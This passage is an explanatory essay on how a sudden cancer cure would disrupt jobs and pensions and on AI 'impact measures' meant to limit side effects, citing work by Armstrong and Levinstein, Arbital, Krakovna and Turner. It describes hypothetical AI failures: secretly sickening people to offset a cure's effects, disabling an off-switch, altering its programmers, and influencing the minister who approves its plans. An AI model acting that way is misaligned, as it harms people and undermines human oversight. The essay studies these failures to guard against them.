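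If 3 per cent of a cancer hospital's staff retire or leave each year and the need for treatment falls by 2 per cent a year, the hospital can shrink without dismissing anybody and will still hire some people. If the need instead falls by 95 per cent in ten years, ordinary departures reduce the staff by only 26 per cent. Most of the remaining staff then have to look for different work at about the same time.

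Age makes a similar difference to pensions. The woman with the $20,000 pension needs another $40,000 to cover two more years. Ignoring interest, a 25-year-old could cover this by saving $1,000 a year until she is 65. Someone who learns of the cure at 60 would need to save $8,000 a year. Someone who has already retired can't save it, so either her pension would have to fall to about $18,200 a year or somebody else would have to pay the difference.

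A slow cure would avoid most of these losses, but many more people would die while everyone else adjusted. Cancer kills more than 600,000 Americans each year, according to Javorsky, so it's hard to see how sparing hospitals and pension funds some trouble could justify even a few months' delay. Governments could do more good by preparing, for example by paying for retraining before the wards empty.

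In a footnote, Amodei calls the pace he describes "probably close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence". He gives no calculation for this, and it would be difficult to make one, but even he, whose optimistic forecast is the most famous, thinks that going much faster could be dangerous. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hassabis also expects trouble, and foresees a new golden age of discovery only after a shakeout lasting 10 or 15 years.

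### People change their plans

The figures above don't account for how people would respond to knowing about the cure. The pension example assumes that everyone still retires at the same age and saves as much as before. If people work for one more year, they draw their pensions for 21 years instead of 22, and payments rise by 5 per cent rather than 10. If they work for two more years, payments don't rise, and the fund also collects two more years of contributions.

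The American economist Robert Lucas described this problem in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Economists at the time predicted the effects of a new policy by measuring how people had behaved in the past and assuming they would continue to behave that way. Lucas objected that people's past behaviour was a response to the conditions of the time. A policy that changes those conditions also changes the behaviour, so the measured pattern no longer predicts the policy's effects. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*. Lucas had government policy in mind, but a sudden cure for cancer would cause the same difficulty.

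For example, records from the past 50 years might show that people aged 60 save 10 per cent of their income. They chose that amount when they had perhaps a one in four chance of getting a serious cancer and most expected to die in their eighties. After the cure, some would save more because their money would have to last longer. Others, who had been saving in case they became ill, might spend that money. A forecaster couldn't tell from the records which group would be larger.

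People who expect to live longer are more likely to want an annuity, and companies that based their prices on earlier customers would lose money on the new ones. Healthy people might drop their health insurance once they no longer feared cancer, and insurers would then have to raise premiums because their remaining customers would be sicker. If lung cancer were easy to treat, some people would start smoking again or never quit. More of them would then die of heart disease, so the cure would add less than 2.6 years to life expectancy.

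People may also react before the cure exists. Suppose a company credibly announces in 2030 that it will have a cure by 2036. Medical students would have good reason not to train as cancer specialists, and hospitals would hesitate to buy new radiotherapy machines. In 2033 there would still be as many cancer patients, but there could be too few doctors to treat them. If the cure then failed, the shortage would last for years, because training a specialist takes about a decade.

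Lucas still thought economists could forecast, but he wanted them to model what people are trying to achieve and what they know, and to work out from this how they would behave under new conditions. A forecaster who knows that people save for old age can predict that they will save more when old age lasts longer. To predict how much more, she needs to know how they feel about risk, how much they care about leaving money to their children and whether they believe the announcement. All of this is hard to measure, and people don't know some of it about themselves until they have to decide.

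## Asking for a cure and no other change

Nobody can predict exactly how people will respond to a cure, but whoever asks for one could add "and change nothing else". This instruction would seem to protect the laboratories and the vultures without anyone having to list them. From about 2015, several groups of researchers tried to turn the idea into a formula. Most of their difficulties arise because a cure is supposed to change the world, in many ways that nobody would want to prevent.

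### Subtracting a penalty for change

An *impact measure* is a number for how far an action moves the world from a *baseline*, such as the state the world would have been in if the AI had done nothing. The designer subtracts it from the score:

score = task reward − λ × distance from the baseline

The number λ (lambda) sets how many points the system loses for each unit of change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking over other patients' laboratories raises the task reward by 3 points and changes the rest of the world by 30 units. If λ is 1, taking them over would lose the system 27 points overall, so it leaves the laboratories alone without anyone having to tell it what they are for.

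Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed a formula of this kind in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* for goals such as "cure cancer" and "filter spam". Their baseline is the world in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the future it expects if the signal gets through (X) with the one it expects if the signal doesn't (¬X).

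To measure the distance between these futures, they would describe the world by millions or even billions of unrelated readings. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a possible set of readings and the maximum is over all such sets. People don't have to care about any particular reading. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with enough of them, a system could not gain much power without disturbing some.

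A cancer cure would also disturb some of them. For instance, it would move drug companies' share prices, and the formula doesn't distinguish that from a change that hurts somebody.

### The penalty selects a worse cure

*Low impact*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists consequences of a cancer cure that an AI should allow. People notice that they are well, hospital incomes drop, and the world's population rises. If the AI is penalized for these changes, it has a reason to undo them, a behavior called *offsetting*. In the article's example, an AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the number of deaths each year the same as before.

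Suppose a cure earns 100 points. It moves the death rate by 40 units, hospital income by 15 and population by 5, a total distance of 60. The system could also cure cancer and then secretly make enough people ill with other diseases to restore the old death rate. The population stops growing and the hospitals recover most of their income, so the remaining distance is only 6. The secret operation costs 4 points. With λ at 1, the scores are:

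| Plan | Task reward | Distance | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure cancer | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Cure cancer and secretly restore the old death rate | 100 | 6 | 4 | 90 |

The system chooses the third plan. Secrecy helps it, because a public scandal would be another change.

Changing λ, the penalty per unit of disruption, doesn't help much. The cure alone scores 100 − 60λ, and the cure with the killings scores 96 − 6λ, so the cure alone scores higher only if λ is below about 0.07. At that level, the system would also buy up the laboratories, because doing so would add 3 points and the 30 units of disruption would subtract only 2.1. If λ is between about 0.07 and 16, the system kills people, and above 16 it does nothing.

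Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty so large that the AI does nothing, then reducing it until the AI does something useful. They warn that this may be unsafe, because one small reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In the example, this happens when the penalty reaches 16, and the first plan the AI carries out is the one with the killings.

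### Exempting what the cure causes

A designer could respond by excluding all of the cure's effects from the distance. The honest cure then scores the full 100. The killings are a separate action, so their effects still count. They move the world back by about 54 units, which lowers the other plan's score to 42.

This exemption allows too much. In an Arbital example, an AI paints cars pink with tiny self-copying machines. The machines keep copying themselves after the cars are pink, and everything they then consume is a consequence of the paint. A cancer cure that copied itself and consumed the biosphere would be exempt for the same reason. The deaths from the drug with the hidden toxin would also be exempt, since people died only because they had taken the medicine.

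Arbital considers exempting only the usual consequences of a completed task. Nearly every way of painting a car pink leads people to notice the colour, but very few destroy the neighbourhood. Similarly, almost any cancer cure would reduce the income of cancer clinics. But usual consequences may still be bad. The article notes that an AI shutting down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity rather than aim for a typical release. If most cancer drugs damaged the heart, an AI with this exemption would have no reason to look for one that didn't.

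Armstrong and Levinstein describe a more promising comparison, using share advice as an example. The owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune grows tenfold within a year. The AI is penalised only for differences between two worlds that both contain this announcement, one where the AI gave the advice and one where a random tip happened to work.

For a cancer cure, the second world is like one in which somebody finds the cure in a drawer. Clinics lose income in both worlds, so their loss doesn't add to the distance between the two. Taking laboratories away from other patients does add to it, because that happens only in the world where the AI makes the cure. A hidden toxin would also add to it, since a cure found by luck would be unlikely to contain one. The comparison therefore roughly separates the effects of having a cure from the effects of how the AI obtained it.

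However, Armstrong and Levinstein want the lucky result to have a reasonable chance of happening without the AI. A random tip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the best of 1,000 shares. Scientists picking at random from 1,000 candidate drugs, one of which works, would have the same chance. If no known compound can cure the cancer, which is when people most need an AI's help, the chance is practically zero, and the AI has to compare its work with a very strange world in which a cure turned up anyway.

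### Weather, frozen worlds and a second machine

Small changes in the weather can grow until they alter storms on the other side of the world. Any action by an AI, even moving air with a cooling fan, would eventually change where nearly every molecule in the atmosphere ends up. According to Arbital, a measure that counts all these changes could give every plan the largest possible distance. If that distance is 1,000, the system subtracts the same amount from every score, so the ranking is the same as with no penalty, and a deliberate hurricane is penalized no more than an accidental one.

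Such a system might pass its early tests. If its first model of the world is simple, most actions appear to affect only a few things, and the penalty works. The penalty stops working as intended when the system learns enough physics to predict that everything it does affects everything else.

One answer is to count only effects that the AI can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. He eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't think this should count as a high impact, because many minor events could have swung the result. But the same rule might let an AI release poison as long as it couldn't predict who would be hurt, a concern raised on Arbital. A measure that counted the expected number of victims, whoever they were, would catch this,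 but someone has to decide that it should count victims.

A system can also reduce its distance from the baseline by controlling everything else. In Arbital's examples, an AI installs a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather, or alters its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done without it. After curing cancer, it might try to keep researchers working on the disease even though it no longer exists, because they would have kept working on it without the AI.

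The restriction on other changes can also fail when there are two AIs. Suppose both have the same task, and each would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each predicts that the world would end up much the same without its own work, so each counts its impact as almost zero. Two systems told to cure the same cancer could buy up the laboratories together, because each predicts that the other would have bought them anyway. Arbital credits Armstrong with first noticing the problem.

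Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI ignore the others, but admit that this only patches this one case. They also show how the gap could be useful. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, one AI can calculate a laser's horizontal aim and another its vertical aim, each acting as though the other were switched off. Neither expects its own answer to make the laser hit the asteroid, so each counts its impact as low, but using both answers together saves the planet.

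### The vase on the conveyor belt

These arguments were about very powerful imaginary machines. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind tested similar problems in *grid worlds*, simple computer games in which an agent moves around a small board.

Their measure, relative reachability, counts the situations that the agent can no longer bring about. R(x; y) is close to 1 if the agent can get from situation x to situation y quickly, lower if it takes longer, and 0 if it can't get there at all. For a current situation s, a baseline s′ and a set S of all possible situations, the distance is

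d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum is over every situation y in S. Suppose a room has 10 possible arrangements. Without the agent's action, all 10 could still come about, but after it breaks a vase only 6 can. Ignoring how long each takes, the distance is 4/10, or 0.4. Walking around the vase costs nothing. An agent making an omelette does pay for breaking the eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette makes this worthwhile.

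The team compared three baselines. In one game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. In another, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it falls off the end and breaks.

| Baseline | Does the agent take the diner's sushi? | Does it put the vase back on the belt? |
|---|---|---|
| The situation at the start | Yes | No |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | No | Yes |
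| What would happen if the agent skipped only its latest action | No | No |

These results are for relative reachability with a penalty for longer routes. With the starting situation as the baseline, the agent stops the diner from eating the sushi because eating it is irreversible. In the second baseline, the agent never acts and the vase breaks, so an unbroken vase counts as a change. The agent therefore moves the vase to safety, collects the reward, and puts it back so that it breaks, which is the same pattern as in the cancer example.

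The third baseline, called *stepwise inaction*, avoids this because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. In the cancer example, the system loses 60 points for the cure. Restoring the old death rate would then count as a new change and lose it about 54 points, plus another 4, for a final score of −18. The cure alone still scores 40, so the system chooses it.

### Keeping other goals within reach

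Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of situations with a list of goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent its main task and a set of extra goals, which can be random. The penalty is the change in how well the agent could pursue those goals:

score = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s. Qᵢ is the best total the agent could expect on extra goal i after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose two extra goals are worth 5 and 4 if the agent does nothing. Breaking a vase leaves the first at 5 and reduces the second to 1. The penalty is 3/9 before weighting, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.22 points.

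The extra goals don't have to mention vases. Turner and colleagues reasoned that breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including whatever the designer really wanted. In the simple games, as few as five random goals were enough for the AI to avoid side effects.

The formula also penalises the agent for becoming *more* able to achieve its extra goals. A penalty that counted only losses of ability would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so lets it pursue its goals for longer.

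The team tested AUP and relative reachability in five games:

| What the agent should do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, compared with never acting | AUP, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate without trapping it in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Leave the off-switch alone | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
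| Rescue a vase and not put it back | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Let a pallet reach the person waiting for it | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability used the never-acting baseline in these tests, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five games if it used AUP's design choices. The successful version of AUP also had a perfect model of each game. A version that had to learn without one failed the off-switch test because it didn't look far enough ahead to account for the switch's effect.

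These games had only dozens of possible situations. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved on to SafeLife, a set of games with billions. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the games, called avoiding side effects "a large and unsolved problem".

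The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but it can easily wreck them, sometimes just by standing next to them. The researchers measured how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. This time they used just one extra goal. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and the goal was to make that number large.

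AUP did less damage than an ordinary agent in all four tasks. It did 28 per cent as much in the easiest building task, 63 per cent as much in a more crowded one, and about 75 per cent as much when the job was to remove red patterns. In the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing at random, it did 39 per cent as much damage and earned 11 per cent more reward. In the crowded task it earned less reward than the ordinary agent.

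A much simpler penalty, which counted every square that differed from the start, caused less damage than AUP in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself. But when new cells kept appearing, an agent with this penalty usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. An economy is much more like this task, because prices and populations change whatever the AI does.

Turner and colleagues also tried larger penalties. The agent became more cautious, and then stopped moving altogether.

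### Preparing for tasks nobody has set

The stepwise baseline prevents an agent from undoing the good it has done, but it gives the agent no reason to repair damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to a shop. It opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so the baseline already includes the broken vase, and closing the door does not reduce the agent's penalty.

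The same problem could arise outside a game. In the diclofenac case, a system that had put the drug on the market and then learned that vultures were dying would get no credit for withdrawing it.

Krakovna and colleagues went back to comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted. They also changed the penalty into a bonus for leaving the world fit for other tasks. The agent imagines that somebody will next ask for something else, such as putting flowers in the vase, and gains points if it could still do it. The bonus is

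β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ

F(i) is the probability of future task i, Vᵢ is how well the agent could do it, and β is the importance of future tasks. D is 1 at the end of the current task and smaller before then.

To stop the agent from taking the diner's sushi for later use, the formula compares it with an imaginary agent that did nothing. If the real agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the idle one needs n′, then in a world without chance events Vᵢ is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. With γ at 0.9 and n′ at 5, an agent that needs 8 steps gets 0.43. An agent that needs 5 steps gets 0.59, and so does one that needs 3, because the formula gives no extra reward for finishing faster than the idle agent.

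In the sushi game and three games with possible side effects, an agent that calculated this exactly caused neither interference nor damage. In a harder game with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An approximate version averaged about one side effect per game, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

But the agent again has a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues accept this, because closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, and people want the agent to do that. They argue that whether offsetting is good depends on whether the effect was part of the task. They suggest settling this through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact and not just for lifting it off the belt.

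That works for the vase because putting it back undoes the task, but it works less well for cancer. A system rewarded for every year in which nobody has cancer could still make people die of something else, because their deaths would not undo the cure. The reward would have to include the lives saved as well as the absence of the disease. Even then, it would not determine whether the system should prop up the income of cancer clinics, which nobody asked it to reduce.

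### Adding up other people's gains and losses

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, wanted an agent to consider how its actions affect others. When it finishes a task, they add a term to its reward:

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V is a possible account of how well others will do from the final situation s′, and P(V) is its probability. The α's are "caring coefficients". If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and if α₁ is 0, it ignores its own task. Each person or group can also have a separate coefficient.

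The new term handles a cure's price effects much better than a distance does. Suppose clinic owners lose 15 units and the insurers and patients who used to pay them gain 15. A distance that tracked both would record 30 units of change. If all the coefficients are 1, the new term is zero, and the system has no reason to prop up the clinics or kill anyone to refill them.

Adding up gains and losses also permits serious harm. If buying up laboratories gives cancer patients 50 units and takes 30 from other patients, the total is 20 and the system goes ahead. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer other versions. One counts only the person who ends up worst off. Another counts losses compared with the starting situation and ignores gains, which would protect the other patients' 30 units. But it would also count the clinic owners' loss of 15, even though somebody else has the money. That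 version can still reward offsetting, in which the agent does some harm and then just enough good to balance it.

The choice between these formulas is moral, and a government faces the same choice when it decides whether to compensate people. The agent also needs to know how well others will do, which is difficult if they change their plans. In the basic version, the other agents act only after the first has finished, and they follow fixed habits, so nobody retires later or drops their health insurance because a cure has arrived.

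### What the games leave out

In the sushi game, no one pays for the sushi, the diner can't go to another restaurant, and the restaurant can't go bankrupt. A method that puts the vase back on the belt would probably do something similar in a health system, so failing that game is useful evidence against a method. Passing it is much weaker evidence that the method is safe, because none of these games tests whether an agent can tell a harmless price change from one that makes a clinic stop screening for heart disease.

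If the system bought up the laboratories, it would gain options, so relative reachability, which counts only lost options, might penalize the purchase very little. AUP would penalize the gain in power, but the size of the penalty would have no clear connection to how long other patients wait.

A closed clinic can usually reopen, so a measure of what is still possible may treat its closure as minor. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their formula accounts for how long it takes to reach a situation, but not for what else that requires. It would therefore leave out the money a town would have to spend to get its nurses back.

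It may also be unclear what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with that, spilling coffee over the passengers doesn't count as a side effect. Likewise, if an AI already schedules a hospital's operations, a sudden stop would cause chaos, and almost any harm the AI did would look small in comparison.

Relative reachability also requires a lot of calculation. Its exact version compares every pair of situations, so a game with 1,000 situations needs a million comparisons, and nobody can list all the situations of an economy. *SafeLife* reduced this limitation but did not remove it. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also points out that it is hard to define a measure of side effects that suits many different settings.

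*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mainly looked for language-model agents' side effects during testing, for instance by replacing real tools with simulated ones so that a risky action does no damage. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, did adapt AUP's penalty to such agents, increasing λ after a harmful outcome and reducing it after a safe one. They report that the rate of harm stayed close to their target. This adjustment depends on somebody noticing the harm, which took years in the case of the vultures.

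*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a more common restraint, which is to keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training. This limits changes in the model's behaviour, but a small change in behaviour can still have a large effect on the world, which is what an impact measure limits. For example, one unusual purchase order may be enough to close a laboratory to other patients. The paper adds that such limits also reduce how much good a system can do, and suggests having systems learn people's preferences as they work.

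### Asking people about the large effects

Impact measures were attractive mainly because they might be simpler than human values. If the system changed as little as possible, designers would not have to explain why a death is worse than a pink car. Arbital questions whether the measure can stay simple when the request is for a cure. To allow hospital incomes to fall but forbid a cure that consumes the biosphere, the system must distinguish acceptable consequences from bad ones, which already depends on what people value.

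A fall in hospital income is acceptable if it comes from patients recovering, but not if it comes from the AI system hiring away the staff who treat them. The measured drop might be the same in both cases.

One reason not to give up on the measures altogether is that they may require less information from people than a complete account of their values would. Krakovna and colleagues argue that describing tasks people might want done later is simpler than defining every side effect, and they suggest learning from human feedback which tasks matter. This seems right for household objects but is less convincing for a health system, where deciding which future tasks matter involves much the same disagreements as deciding who should get treatment.

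The other reason, which comes from Arbital, is that people could use a measure to identify which effects to review. Before acting, the system would list the large effects of its plan in order of size, and people would decide which to allow. In the cure example, the list would begin with fewer deaths (40 units), less hospital income (15 units) and a larger population (5 units). A health minister could approve all three, perhaps arrange help for the clinics, and tell the system to keep all other effects as small as possible.

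The minister now separates good effects from bad, so the measure only has to ensure that no large effect is missing from the list. That is still demanding, because the lives saved and the lives taken cancel out if the system lists only the final distance from the baseline. The plan with the secret killings would then show only 6 units and look harmless. To prevent this, the list would have to show the effects of each step separately.

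Arbital also warns that a system may gain by influencing the people who approve its plans. If the minister's approval removes 40 units from the penalty, the system has a strong reason to persuade the minister. The minister can approve only the effects that the system predicts. It could easily list falling hospital incomes, but a list made in 1993 for a request to relieve pain in cattle would have left out the effect on vultures.
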